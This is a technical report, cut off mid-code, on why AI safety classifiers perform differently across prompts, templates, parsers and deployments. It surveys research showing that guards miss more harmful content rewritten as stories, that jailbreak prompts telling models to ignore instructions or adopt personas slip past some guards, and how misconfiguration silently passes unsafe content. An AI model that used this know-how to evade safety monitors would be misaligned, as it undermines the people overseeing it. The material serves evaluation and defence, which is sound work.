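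Inputs whose scores varied more across prompts had more errors. In the 10% of inputs that varied most, between 44% and 53% of the verdicts were wrong. This link is partly arithmetic, because if the prompts split nine to six on an image, at least six verdicts must be wrong whatever the correct label is. For choosing inputs for human review, the uncertainty of the average score usually identified errors better than the spread across prompts.

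### What averaging over prompts repairs

The simplest remedy is to run all the prompts and average their scores. Weng, Li and Martin evaluated this with negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the judge gives to the correct label. Lower is better, and a judge that always answers 0.5 gets 0.693.

This measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If an unsafe image scores 0.99 under one prompt and 0.01 under another, the penalties are 0.01 and 4.61, which average 2.31. Averaging the scores first gives 0.5, which has a penalty of 0.69. The averaged score's penalty can never exceed the average penalty of the individual prompts, because −ln is a convex function.

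Single prompts were badly overconfident, with a typical prompt's confidence exceeding its accuracy by 18 to 34 points. For every model on both benchmarks, a typical prompt received a worse penalty than always answering 0.5 would have. Averaging over 15 prompts beat the best single prompt in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark, even when the researchers used the test labels to find that prompt. Averaging three prompts typically gave 60% of the improvement, five gave 76% and seven 83%.

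The ranking improved much less. By ROC-AUC, the averaged score usually beat only eight or nine of the 15 prompts, so it ranked images about as well as a typical prompt. Averaging is most useful to an operator who needs a trustworthy probability or has no labels for choosing a prompt. It won't necessarily catch more unsafe images at the same false-positive rate.

A team with labelled data can instead choose one prompt and fit a correction to its scores. The table compares the options by negative log-likelihood, averaged over the seven models. All prompts were chosen and all corrections fitted on training data from UnsafeBench.

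| Method | Runs per input | UnsafeBench | HoliSafe-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer 0.403, the unsafe share in training | 0 | 0.666 | 0.685 |
| Average of 15 prompts | 15 | 0.624 | 0.743 |
| One chosen prompt, corrected | 1 | 0.546 | 0.680 |
| Average of 15 prompts, corrected | 15 | 0.566 | 0.651 |

On the benchmark that supplied the labels, the single corrected prompt performed best and needed only one run. On the other benchmark, the corrected average performed best, but it was only slightly better than giving the same answer every time, regardless of the images. A team that picks a prompt by its score also has to report results on data it didn't use to choose the prompt.

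Averaging over several prompts makes the whole set part of the classifier, so a team has to use the same set in evaluation and deployment. If it evaluates the average of 15 prompts but deploys only one to save money, the deployed classifier no longer matches the one it evaluated. The prompts also have to state the same policy, because an average over different policies enforces none of them. Zhang suggests that benchmarks report the range across several wordings, but did not test whether combining prompts would make the verdicts more accurate.

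### When the judged text changes instead

Even with the prompt and threshold fixed, the operating point can move. Weng, Li and Martin set thresholds that gave a 5% false positive rate on the UnsafeBench training data. At the same thresholds on HoliSafe-Bench, the rate rose to between 16% and 17%, and to 19.5% for the single corrected prompt. The content was different, and the prompts had to be reworded to mention a question as well as an image.

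In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of a response's style from that of its content. They took 100 responses with human labels, half of them unsafe, and had a language model rewrite each one as bullet points, a news report and a story. People who labelled the rewrites without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels in 99% to 100% of cases. Four judges then classified the originals and the rewrites with the same settings. All four were trained safety classifiers, so weakness to changes in style is not specific to prompted general models.

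| Judge | Unsafe responses missed, original → story | Safe responses flagged, original → story |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% |

The HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose by 24 percentage points for stories and by 12 for news reports, while bullet points had little effect on any judge. Each group has only 50 responses, so the 24-point rise is 12 responses, and the smaller changes could be chance.

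Unlike Zhang, who changed only the template T, Eiras and colleagues changed only the content x. A filter that uses the same prompt in training and deployment can therefore still miss more unsafe content when users ask for answers as stories.

Three of the four judges flagged fewer safe stories and fewer unsafe ones. For ShieldGemma, the signal detection model gives almost the same d′ before and after (1.28 and 1.23), so nearly all of the change is a shift in the scores. Lowering the threshold is a poor remedy because the shift affects only the stories. A threshold low enough to restore recall on them would also flag more safe text in every other style.

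## How can a mismatch make a classifier look better than it is?

A guard's benchmark score applies only to the combination of weights, prompt, threshold and parser used in the test. If an operator runs a different combination, the score may overstate how well the guard performs for them. A benchmark can also exaggerate a guard's lead over its rivals if the experimenter ran the rivals in a worse combination than an operator would use.

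A team can make its classifier look better than it is in four ways, even without intending to mislead. It can test with the training prompt but deploy with another, pick whichever of several prompts scores best on the test set, run competing guard models with a prompt they weren't trained on, or leave unreadable outputs out of the score.

### Testing with one prompt and deploying with another

A product team that rewrites a guard's prompt after testing can lose accuracy without noticing, up to 14.6 points in Young's experiment. A guard's developers sometimes create such a gap between testing and deployment themselves. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) presents a 0.6-billion-parameter guard for Russian and English. Its chat template ends the prompt with an instruction to judge the request if the last message has the role "user", or the reply if the role is "assistant".

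In a product, a reply has the assistant role. For the benchmarks, however, Oblakov and colleagues entered an empty user message and then the reply as a second user message. The guard therefore never received the original request and was instructed to judge the reply as if it were a request. The team acknowledges that it hardly tested the form it recommends for deployment.

Their only check used English replies from the Aegis-2.0 dataset. Switching to the recommended form lowered macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe content, from 0.807 to 0.799. This is a difference of roughly seven of the 813 replies, so the published figure is slightly too high on this dataset. The effect on Russian replies is unknown. Switching could raise or lower the score, because the recommended form both adds the request and changes the instruction.

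### Choosing the best prompt on the test set

Suppose a team tests ten prompts on the same 500 items, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 85%. Each result has a standard error of 1.6 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten would score, on average, about 2.5 points higher than it would on new data. Prompts for the same model share many errors, so the real gap is smaller. With a correlation of 0.75 between the results, it would be about 1.2 points.

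Often one prompt really is better, and wording can change a judge's results by far more than 2.5 points. Anyone who deploys that prompt then gets a real gain. The score is still misleading for operators who write their own prompts, and in comparisons with classifiers that were tested with only one prompt.

*One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) measured both overestimates and underestimates in the scores of embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers for comparing meanings. Many of these models take a short instruction along with the text, but the main benchmark, MTEB, scores each model with only one instruction per task. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen ran six models on 11 datasets, with about 40 suitable instructions for each dataset, and checked where the official score fell among the results.

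Qwen3's embedding model had an official score well above the typical result on a retrieval task. The BGE family's official scores on three other tasks were near the bottom, and in a few cases far below nearly all the other results. The standard deviation across instructions was typically 2% to 6% of the average score, but reached 30% to 45% for some combinations of BGE model and task.

Most models had official scores above the median. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers try several analyses and report the favourable one, and note that a developer can do it without realising. Another, harmless explanation is that a model may do best with the instruction its developer used in training, in which case an operator who copies that instruction would get the official score.

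Selecting instructions also changed the ranking. The largest BGE model rose from fifth place to third when it was given its best instruction on every task and the other models kept the default. By giving one model its best instructions and the others their worst, the researchers could put any of the six models first, including the one that normally came last. No public leaderboard selects prompts this way, but a paper whose authors choose the prompts for every model could come close to doing so.

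These results show that a single default prompt can mislead in either direction. The size of the effect may differ for guards, because all six models had at most 0.6 billion parameters and the instructions averaged eight words, far fewer than a safety policy.

Teams can fit other decisions to a test set too. Oblakov and colleagues used three of their datasets to accept or reject changes to the guard, and kept a fourth aside until the model was final. On the fourth, the guard flagged 40 of 71 safe replies (56%), compared with 4% and 19% on two of the development sets. The replies in the fourth set were unusual because they continued role-plays from jailbreak attempts, so the gap does not measure the effect of selection alone.

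### How a stricter prompt can win the test and fail in use

The share of harmful items in the test set can also make the wrong prompt look better. Suppose a safety classifier has 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate with prompt A, and 95% recall and a 30% false-positive rate with prompt B.

| Measure | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 65% of items harmful | 85.25% | 86.25% |
| Accuracy, 7% harmful | 93.95% | 71.75% |
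| Accuracy, 1% harmful | 94.85% | 70.25% |
| F1, 65% harmful | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| F1, 1% harmful | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| False alarms per 100,000 requests, 1% harmful | 4,950 | 29,700 |

Accuracy is recall times the share of items that are harmful, plus the share of safe items passed times the share of items that are safe. For prompt B on the first test set, that is 0.95 × 0.65 + 0.70 × 0.35 = 0.8625. B has the higher accuracy only if more than 62.5% of the items are harmful. In Young's test set, 64.7% were harmful, just above that threshold.

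If 1% of traffic is harmful, every 100,000 requests include 1,000 harmful ones, of which B catches 950 and A catches 800. B raises 165 more false alarms for each extra harmful request it catches. The 1% is an assumption, and each operator's share will differ. For comparison, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* reports that about 7% of ToxicChat's test prompts, which come from users of a public chatbot demo, are toxic.

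B wins the test because the fixed threshold gives it a stricter operating point, even though it separates harmful from safe items less well. In the signal detection model, d′ is 2.49 for A and 2.17 for B. If the team kept A and lowered the threshold until recall reached 95%, the false-positive rate would be 20% instead of B's 30%, and accuracy on the harmful-heavy test would rise to 89.75%.

### Rival guards with the wrong prompt or policy

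*Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline* (Rao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proposes filtering attacks with a lightweight classifier based on word frequencies. In the paper's first version (December 2025), this classifier caught 96.5% of attacks and passed 87.0% of harmless prompts, while ShieldGemma 2B caught only 4.6% of attacks and passed 97.8% of harmless prompts. ShieldGemma's accuracy was 35.1%, compared with about 67% for blocking every prompt.

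A revision from June 2026 adds five other released guards and tests all six on three sets of jailbreak prompts. The second set contains attacks from sources that the team left out of training, and the third contains disguised attacks. The table shows F1 scores for some of the classifiers.

| Classifier | Mixed sources | New sources | Disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao's small neural classifier | 0.960 | 0.981 | 0.927 |
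| WildGuard 7B | 0.709 | 0.899 | 0.628 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.437 | 0.033 | 0.373 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Llama Guard ran with its own chat template. Rao and colleagues attribute its score of zero to its taxonomy, which has no category for prompt injection. Many of the attacks tell the model to ignore its instructions or adopt a persona without asking for anything harmful, so "safe" would be the correct answer under Llama Guard's own policy.

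This probably doesn't explain a score of exactly zero. The second test set has 3,196 attacks, and an F1 score that rounds to 0.000 means the guard caught none of them. Even a guard that flagged one attack in 1,000 would have only a 4% chance of catching none. The set also draws on AdvBench and HarmBench, which contain openly harmful requests of the kind Llama Guard's categories cover.

Oblakov and colleagues ran the same one-billion-parameter guard on 4,417 prompt injection attacks in English, and it caught 68% of them. The attacks were different, but the taxonomy had the same gap. Rao and colleagues rule out a parsing error, but a fault in the set-up still seems possible. Running the guard on a few plainly harmful requests would test for such a fault, because a working Llama Guard should flag them.

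If the zero is correct, it is a reason for operators not to rely on this guard to detect jailbreak attempts as such. It does not show that the guard is bad at recognising harmful content, or that Rao's classifiers would be better at it.

ShieldGemma's low recall is a different case, because Rao's team gave it a jailbreak policy they also used for IBM's Granite Guardian. The result shows how ShieldGemma performs with that policy, but not how many of its misses the policy's wording caused. Better wording might not have helped much, since ShieldGemma 2B came 23rd out of 35 in Oblakov's comparison, which used each guard's published prompt.

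Training data gave Rao's classifiers a further advantage. The team also trained Gemma 2 2B, a general model from the family on which Google based ShieldGemma, using the same jailbreak data. It scored 0.974 on the mixed-source set, slightly more than any of the team's own classifiers. Most of their lead over released guards therefore came from training on this task and these labels. The word-frequency classifier also depended heavily on familiar sources, and its recall on attacks from new sources was only 27%.

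The classes in the second set are extremely imbalanced. It is 97% attacks, so a filter that flags everything scores 0.985. Rao and colleagues point out that Meta's Prompt Guard scored 0.984 on it while flagging all 100 harmless prompts.

### A comparison that uses each guard's own format

Oblakov's team avoided the shared prompt by writing a separate adapter for each of 35 guards. Each adapter reproduced the guard's published prompt, decoding settings and parser. The team then ran all the guards on 44 datasets in 19 groups, and HiveTraceGuard-Pro came third overall.

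This protocol removes one unfair advantage but leaves others. The team had built three of the 19 groups themselves and used them during development. Without those three, their guard came fifth. The guard missed only four of 4,417 Russian injection attacks, but at least 27% of that test set overlaps with its training data.

Classifiers run with their native prompts may also be following different policies. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's template lists jailbreaks and prompt injection as unsafe, but Llama Guard 4's categories include neither. Llama Guard 4 caught 53% of the same Russian attacks, and some of its misses may be correct under its own policy.

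The adapters did not fully preserve the native format for replies. Every guard received the reply alone, as a user message, although Meta's instructions for Llama Guard require the request as context. Llama Guard 4 missed 69% of the harmful replies in the team's Russian test, and it might have missed fewer in its native format. Oblakov and colleagues caution that an unexpectedly low score for a rival may come from the adapter or the benchmark.

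The same weights sometimes got different scores. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's F1 on those Russian replies was 0.756 in the program that compared all the guards and 0.671 in the team's internal program. The internal program recorded only 15 more false alarms and one more miss, but these lowered F1 that much because only 61 of the 945 replies were harmful.

### Leaving unreadable outputs out of the count

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten language models. In one task, which asked for the root causes of software vulnerabilities, Gemma 4 gave only two readable answers out of 1,000, both correct. The benchmark leaves unreadable answers out of the denominator, so the model scored 100% instead of the 0.2% it would have scored if all 1,000 had counted.

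Neither figure measures the model's knowledge well. Gemma 4 scored 70.9% with a standardised prompt and another language model to read the answers. In a second task with the same counting rule, nine of the ten models had inflated scores. Giving their unreadable answers the worst possible mark lowered those scores by a median of 55.9 points.

Leaving out unreadable outputs can inflate a guard's recall more than their overall share suggests, because they may be concentrated among harmful requests. This was apparently the case for Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in Young's test. The guard blocked only half of the harmful prompts, but leaving out its unreadable outputs would give it a recall of 80%.

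Oblakov and colleagues also score only the readable verdicts. They acknowledge that this can raise a score but never lower it, compared with counting unreadable outputs as errors. Their own guard's output was unreadable for three of 77,643 items, while one rival's was unreadable for about a quarter of a dataset, so the rule favours the rivals in this comparison.

Counting every unreadable output as an error overstates a safety filter's error rate. If the filter passes content when the output is unreadable, it is wrong only about the harmful items, and if it blocks that content, it is wrong only about the safe ones. A test should therefore treat unreadable outputs the way the product will.

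### Native templates or one shared prompt?

Running each guard with its native template shows which guard works best when an operator follows the developer's instructions. It does not isolate the quality of the weights, because the guards also differ in policy and answer format.

Some guards have no native policy. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, compared guards in partnership with NVIDIA and published every prompt it wrote or copied. It used the built-in template or the developer's published one where possible. For guards that need a policy from the operator, it wrote one policy for each type of guard and kept that policy the same across three datasets. It also wrote a short instruction for two general models and labelled those results as exploratory.

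The policies Artificial Analysis wrote for the guards are not equivalent. The one for Granite Guardian counts jailbreak attempts as unsafe, but the ones for gpt-oss-safeguard and ShieldGemma do not mention them. gpt-oss-safeguard received definitions and six worked examples, while ShieldGemma received two sentences. Differences between these guards' results may therefore partly reflect differences in their policies.

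Running every guard with one shared prompt shows which guard follows that prompt best. This matters to an operator who has already fixed the policy text or wants to swap guards without changing code. It is a poor way to rank guards in general, because a guard trained on a similar prompt has an advantage.

The choice of rule can change a ranking considerably. Berriche and colleagues put all ten models through one standardised procedure, and nine moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. On a benchmark of 100 questions, the new ranking correlated negatively with the old one (−0.47). The procedure changed decoding and scoring as well as the prompt, so the prompt alone may not have caused these shifts.

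Their procedure would also need to change before anyone used it on guards. It uses a language model to extract the answer from each output, which is reasonable when the benchmark tests knowledge of cybersecurity. But the product's own parser has to be able to read a guard's answer, so an extractor that accepts outputs the parser can't read would hide failures that occur in use.

Native templates are the better default for choosing a guard, provided the labels match the operator's policy and the experimenter compares recall at the same false-positive rate. An operator who intends to use a shared prompt should test that prompt as well. The difference between a guard's two results shows how much recall it loses with the shared prompt.

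## Where do training, evaluation and deployment come apart in practice?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a fake invoice, and the chatbot refuses. A filter on the chatbot's replies should classify the refusal as safe. Before it does, several pieces of software copy, rearrange, shorten and read text, and each step can introduce an error.

| Step | Possible fault | Consequence for the refusal |
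|---|---|---|
| Writing the training prompts | A developer copies the template by hand and alters it | The guard learns a prompt that the deployed software never produces |
| Labelling the messages | The application asks about "User" instead of "Agent" | The guard judges the request for the invoice |
| Rendering the chat template | The template adds, drops or rejects a system message | The guard gets the wrong instructions, or the call fails |
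| Adding special tokens | The template and the tokenizer both add a start token | The prompt opens with two start tokens |
| Shortening long inputs | The software cuts off the beginning or the end | The category list or the refusal itself disappears |
| Opening the answer | The server omits the answer cue, the tokens that begin the guard's turn | The guard may continue the conversation instead of classifying it |
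| Reading the answer | The parser expects another version's labels or category codes | The filter records the wrong category or no verdict |

Some of these faults have occurred in guards. For others, the best evidence comes from general models.

### Copies that drift apart

A safety classifier's prompt template often exists in several places. Anyscale's *Bring any Hugging Face model* shows developers how to fine-tune Llama Guard 2 with a prompt format they enter in the training configuration. The tokenizer also has a chat template, so developers have to keep the two identical.

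IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 is a confirmed case of drift. Its README includes a prompt for developers to paste into their code, which differed from the chat template IBM shipped with the three-billion-parameter version. An update by mrutkows, *Update tokenizer jinja template to support llama.cpp parser*, corrected the tags around the conversation in the README prompt, added a dash before the risk definition and changed "the user message" to "the last user message" in the closing question. It did not change the opening line, which still refers to "the user message" where the chat template has "the last user message in the conversation". IBM warns in the README that any deviation from the prescribed use "may lead to unexpected, potentially unsafe, or harmful outputs".

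A faithful copy sometimes has to include mistakes. Granite's definition of a harmful reply reads "The last 'Assistant' is message considered universally harmful", and the update kept the misplaced "is". For Llama Guard, the ungrammatical version of the task line, "according our safety policy", is probably the original. It appears in Meta's templates for versions 1 and 2, and in the prompt accompanying TensorBlock's *meta-llama/Llama-Guard-3-8B*, a third-party conversion of version 3.

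The documentation can also mislead developers who copy the template by hand. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page for Llama Guard 3 covers two text-only models and one that accepts images. The template contains an image token, which developers have to delete for text-only use. The page also lists one token as the end-of-turn marker but uses a different one in the template.

Even the policy for Llama Guard 2 differs between two of Meta's pages. The model card counts using regulated substances as a drug crime and prostitution as a sex-related crime. The *Llama Guard 2* documentation mentions neither, and its example of a drug crime is creating or trafficking narcotics. A reply that encourages drug use is therefore clearly unsafe under the model card, but could reasonably be classified as safe under the documentation.

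### Templates that change after release

A developer can also change a model's chat template without changing its weights. pcuenq did this to Llama Guard 2 in *template-format*, a one-line change that philschmid merged the same day. The description is blank, so it is unclear from the record what was wrong or what changed.

The line count is a poor measure of the size of the change, because model files often store the entire template on one line. The Granite update also counted as one line, though it rewrote a whole chat template. TensorBlock's conversion of Llama Guard 2 closely matches Meta's documentation, which suggests that the two agreed by the time of the conversion. An operator who downloaded the model before the change could still have the old template under the same model name.

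Third-party copies of a model do not receive such changes automatically. In *Update chat_template in tokenizer_config.json*, mattjcly proposed a new template for a copy of a general-purpose Meta model because the old one lacked the formatting for tool calls. In *Update tokenizer*, alvarobartt updated another copy's tokenizer files to match Meta's, and a commenter pointed out that Meta had changed the chat template too.

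Hugging Face's Transformers library used to apply a default chat template to models that had none. According to a reply in *Chat_template is not set & throwing error*, this caused various issues, and developers now have to set a template explicitly. An evaluation with an older version could therefore have used a prompt that the model's developer never wrote.

### System messages, start tokens and truncation

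Chat applications often start a conversation with a system message, but Meta's Llama Guard templates have places only for User and Agent messages. Cloudflare, which hosts Llama Guard 3, gives a sample call that starts with the system message "You are a friendly assistant", even though its list of parameters requires the roles to alternate between user and assistant. Depending on the template, a server could drop the system message, present it as a user's message or reject the call.

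Granite Guardian's template makes this mistake visible. Before the update, it rejected every system message. The updated version treats the system message as the name of a risk to check for, such as "jailbreak", and raises an error if the name is not on its list. Cloudflare's sample message is not on the list, so it would stop the call.

A lost setting would be harder to notice. Operators can also select the risk through a separate configuration, and the template checks for general harm if it receives neither that configuration nor a system message. If an operator selects "jailbreak" but the server drops the setting, the guard checks whether a message is "universally harmful" instead. A jailbreak that only assigns the model a persona could then pass without any error.

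This template also affects how to interpret Young's finding that Granite Guardian's results hardly changed under other developers' templates. Version 3.2's chat template puts its own task line, risk definition and question around every conversation. Young tested version 3.3. If that version's template does the same, the native instructions may have been present in every condition, and Granite's stability is open to the same doubt as Qwen3Guard's.

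Developers also get conflicting advice about whether they or the server should apply the template. The Hugging Face page for Llama Guard 2 includes an example that sends a message to a chat endpoint, where the server adds the template. The hosting page *LlamaGuard 2 8B* recommends a raw prompt or the completions endpoint instead of the chat interface. A developer who pastes the full native prompt into a chat call may end up with one set of instructions inside another, while sending a bare message to the completions endpoint may leave the guard without instructions.

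Raw prompts can also have the wrong number of start tokens. Meta's templates for Llama Guard 2 and 3 both begin with a start token. TensorBlock's prompt for version 3 does too, but the version 2 prompt in TensorBlock's *meta-llama/Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B* does not. Version 3 would therefore get two start tokens if the software always adds one, and version 2 would get none if the software never does. It is unclear how much either fault would affect the verdicts.

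Truncation can do more obvious damage. Llama Guard 2 has a context of about 8,000 tokens, according to its hosting page. The category list comes near the start of the prompt, and the answer instruction comes at the end. If the software keeps only the last 8,000 tokens of a longer prompt, it deletes the task line and at least part of the policy. If it keeps the first 8,000, it deletes the answer instruction and probably the latest message, which the guard is supposed to assess. For a classifier that takes no instructions, such as Prompt Guard, truncation removes only content.

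Long inputs can make a classifier less accurate even when the software doesn't truncate them. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) placed a harmful passage at different positions in harmless filler. Several guards' F1 scores dropped sharply when the passage came early in a long text, a weakness that a test on short prompts would miss.

### What changed between Llama Guard versions

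| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers around the prompt | Instruction markers | Instruction markers | Special tokens around role names | Different special tokens around role names |
| Last item before the answer | Closing instruction marker | Closing instruction marker | Start of the assistant's turn | Start of the assistant's turn |
| What the guard assesses | The chosen role, with no message singled out | The role's last message | The role's last message | The role's last message |
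| Categories | O1 to O6 | S1 to S11 | S1 to S13, plus S14 for the 8B model | S1 to S14 |
| Meaning of S5 | None | Specialized Advice | Defamation | Defamation |
| Meaning of S10 | None | Self-Harm | Hate | Hate |

Meta inserted Defamation at S5 in Llama Guard 3, which moved every version 2 category from S5 onward up by one. Suppose an application shows a crisis helpline whenever the guard returns S10, the version 2 code for self-harm. After an upgrade to version 3, the application would show the helpline to people who post hateful messages, and the guard would return S11, the old code for sexual content, for messages about self-harm. The upgrade would raise no error, because both codes exist in both versions.

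The risk is greatest when a team updates only part of its software. If it installs a new model but keeps the old category list in the prompt and the old codes in the application, the prompt and application still agree. The guard may return the right codes if it follows the list in its prompt, or the wrong ones if it has memorised the numbering from training. Inan's team shuffled the category numbers when training the first Llama Guard to prevent such memorisation. Even if the guard follows the old list, that list has no categories for defamation or elections, so the operator gives up coverage that the new model could provide.

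A version 3 model given a version 2 prompt would also lack the role markers and answer cue it was trained with. In Young's experiment, Llama Guard 3 1B lost at most 1.1 points under templates that differ far more from its own, which is some reassurance about the safe/unsafe verdict. But the experiment tested only the smallest model and may not have replaced its native instructions. Wrong category codes therefore seem the more likely problem, though an operator cannot rule out a loss of accuracy.

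Different sizes of the same version can also have different category lists. Meta did not optimise Llama Guard 3 1B for S14, Code Interpreter Abuse, and advises operators who need that category to use the 8B model. But Mozilla.ai's documentation for its Llama Guard wrapper describes a template with 14 categories for both sizes. On its page for Llama Guard 4, Meta still describes the list as the categories Llama Guard 3 was trained on.

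### Judging the request or the reply

Llama Guard uses one template with a slot for the role, while ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's NemoGuard have separate templates for requests and replies. In either design, the application has to specify which message the guard should classify. If it specifies "User" when checking the reply in the invoice example, the guard correctly labels the request "unsafe", and the application blocks a harmless refusal.

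Some guards make a similar mistake even with the correct prompt. Lek and colleagues took 250 safe replies and paired each one with a safe request and then an unsafe one. They used each guard's official chat template and asked for a verdict on the reply, so only the request changed. The table shows how much more often the guards flagged the same replies when the request was unsafe.

| Guard | Increase in replies flagged (percentage points) | Increase in average probability of "unsafe" |
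|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 42.4 | 0.386 |
| WildGuard | 30.8 | 0.292 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.8 | 0.206 |
| Granite Guardian | 14.0 | 0.122 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 13.2 | 0.138 |
| LLaDA-Guard (Lek's own guard) | 6.0 | 0.099 |
| NemoGuard | 0.4 | 0.019 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.0 | 0.008 |

Lek and colleagues' results don't fully support their claim that their guard, LLaDA-Guard, has the lowest leakage, with 6% of decisions changing compared with about 30% for WildGuard and several others. Two other guards had less leakage, and only WildGuard and Qwen3Guard reached 30 points. The figures are net increases in unsafe verdicts, so the share of verdicts that changed could be higher if some replies went from unsafe to safe. Qwen3Guard's figure may partly reflect its strict mode, which counts the label "controversial" as unsafe.

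Unlike the others, LLaDA-Guard estimates how probable the words of the reply are if the label is "safe" and if it is "unsafe", then picks the label that fits better. Lek and colleagues argue that this ties the verdict to the reply, because the guard has to account for every word in it.

The paper attributes the near-zero results for NemoGuard and ShieldGemma to their separate templates, but the experiment did not test this explanation. Llama Guard's prompt also changes with the role, and it still leaked. Omitting the request from the template would remove the leakage, but also context that the guard sometimes needs. ShieldGemma may also have changed few verdicts because it flags so little. The 2B and 27B versions had F1 scores below 0.30 on replies from the BeaverTails dataset, despite ranking those replies fairly well. NemoGuard is stronger evidence for separate templates, since its F1 was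 0.77 on the same dataset and its flagged total rose by only one reply out of 250.

Some changes in the experiment may not be errors, because the meaning of a short reply can depend on the request. But a refusal like the one in the invoice example is safe whatever the user asked.

The leakage can create a gap between evaluation and deployment even when the template is the same in both. A team that tests a reply filter mainly on ordinary conversations will see few false positives of this kind, but in deployment the filter will also process refusals to harmful requests. If the team uses the guard as a judge to measure how often its chatbot gives harmful answers, the leakage will make a chatbot that refuses correctly look less safe than it is. A wrong role label also causes refusals to be flagged, so a developer cannot tell from the verdicts alone which fault is responsible.

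### A missing answer cue

The best-documented case of faults in a chat template involves Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, a general model rather than a safety classifier. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran the model on vLLM, open-source software for serving language models. Moonshot's own service had produced 1,286 valid tool calls (structured requests to run an external function) from 4,000 test requests, but on vLLM the model produced only 218.

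The main cause was a missing answer cue. Kimi's chat template adds the cue only if the software passes a parameter called add_generation_prompt. As a security measure, vLLM passes only parameters that the tokenizer's function names explicitly, and Kimi's function accepted this one through a catch-all. vLLM therefore dropped the parameter, and the prompt ended right after the user's message. The model then continued the conversation in plain text instead of making tool calls.

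A second fault affected conversations that already contained tool calls. vLLM converted each empty message into a list with one empty text item. Kimi's template was written for plain text, so it inserted the printed form of the list, including its brackets, into the prompt.

The third fault was in the parser, which required names such as "functions.search:2". When the model wrote "search:2", the parser failed and discarded an otherwise valid call. The model was more likely to write such names when the conversation history contained irregular ones. Moonshot's service corrected the history before the model received the prompt, but the vLLM set-up did not, so the same weights received different input on the two services.

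After the fixes, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007 in the final results, or 971 according to the accompanying text. More than 300 calls were still invalid, and the engineer found that the model sometimes called tools that the request had not offered.

The first two faults produced no error message. In the faulty run, 3,997 of the 4,000 requests returned a result, the same number as after the fixes, so an operator who monitored only whether requests completed would have missed the faults. Moonshot had repaired the template before. According to the changelog reproduced by FriendliAI (2025), on July 15, 2025, it fixed a bug that broke multi-turn tool calls, and three days later it changed the template and the default system prompt.

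A guard's prompt can lose its answer cue in the same way, but whether code should add the cue depends on the model. Mozilla.ai's wrapper deliberately adds no assistant prefix for Llama Guard 3, which should be harmless because Meta's template already ends with the start of the assistant's turn. For Kimi K2, however, leaving out the cue broke most tool calls.

Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3, replaces the text template with a Python program that builds the token sequence directly, which avoids some errors from converting text to tokens. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), vLLM implements both the renderer and the output parser in Python and in Rust, so the two implementations have to produce the same sequence.

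### Reading the verdict

A parser can turn a prompt fault into a "safe" verdict. Mozilla.ai's wrapper marks content as valid unless the output contains the word "unsafe". If a missing cue makes Llama Guard continue the conversation, the output will usually lack that word, and the content will pass. The same rule would let everything through if applied to Granite Guardian, which normally outputs "Yes" rather than "unsafe" when it detects a risk.

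Decoding settings can also differ between evaluation and deployment. Cloudflare's default temperature for Llama Guard 3 is 0.6, while Meta's example code for Llama Guard 4 turns sampling off. At Cloudflare's default, a guard that gives "unsafe" a probability of 60% and "safe" 40% would return "safe" on about one call in three.

An unconfirmed user report shows how hard it can be to trace a fault from the results. In *Accuracy of llama guard looks to low, is it expected?*, a post on a course forum, Llama Guard 3 8B flagged four of 15 harmful prompts and four of eight harmless ones, a higher rate for the harmless prompts. Meta reports a false-positive rate of about 4% on English replies. At that rate, a working guard would flag four or more of eight harmless items less than once in 5,000 runs.

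The harmless prompts may have been harder to classify than the post's example, which asks about the weather. If not, a fault in the set-up is more likely than bad luck. The post gives no cause, but a wrong template, a missing cue or a faulty parser could each have contributed to these numbers.

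## How can a team keep the framing identical and detect when it is not?

A framing mismatch is one cause of training-serving skew, an old problem in machine learning. Google's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide for engineers, defines this skew as a difference between a model's performance in training and its performance in service. It lists three causes: the training and serving pipelines process data differently, the data change over time, or the model's output influences the data it receives later. Keeping the framing identical removes one difference between the pipelines but doesn't address the other two causes, so a guard can still lose recall when users start asking for different things.

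Google recommends using the same code and programming language in the training and deployment pipelines. It also recommends logging some of the live model's inputs so that engineers can compare them with the training inputs. According to Google's guide, this logging significantly improved the quality of YouTube's home page and simplified its code, but the guide gives no figures.

Breck, Cai and colleagues proposed 28 tests for machine-learning systems in *The ML Test Score* (2017) and interviewed 36 teams at Google about them. The paper describes the test for training-serving skew as perhaps the most important and least implemented, even though such skew had caused production problems for many teams. The test logs a sample of live traffic and checks that the training and serving pipelines compute identical inputs for the same example.

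The interviews show that skew is common, but they don't measure how much accuracy a prompted guard loses because of it. Prompts are easier to check than many other inputs because filling in a template involves no randomness. If the same messages produce different tokens in two pipelines, someone has made either an error or a deliberate change.

### One rendering function

A team can prevent most copying errors by having the training-data builder, the evaluation harness and the server share one versioned function that turns messages into tokens.

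```
release = load_release("guard-v7")  # weights, template, policy, decoding, parser, threshold

def render(messages, role):
    text = release.template.fill(release.policy, messages, role)
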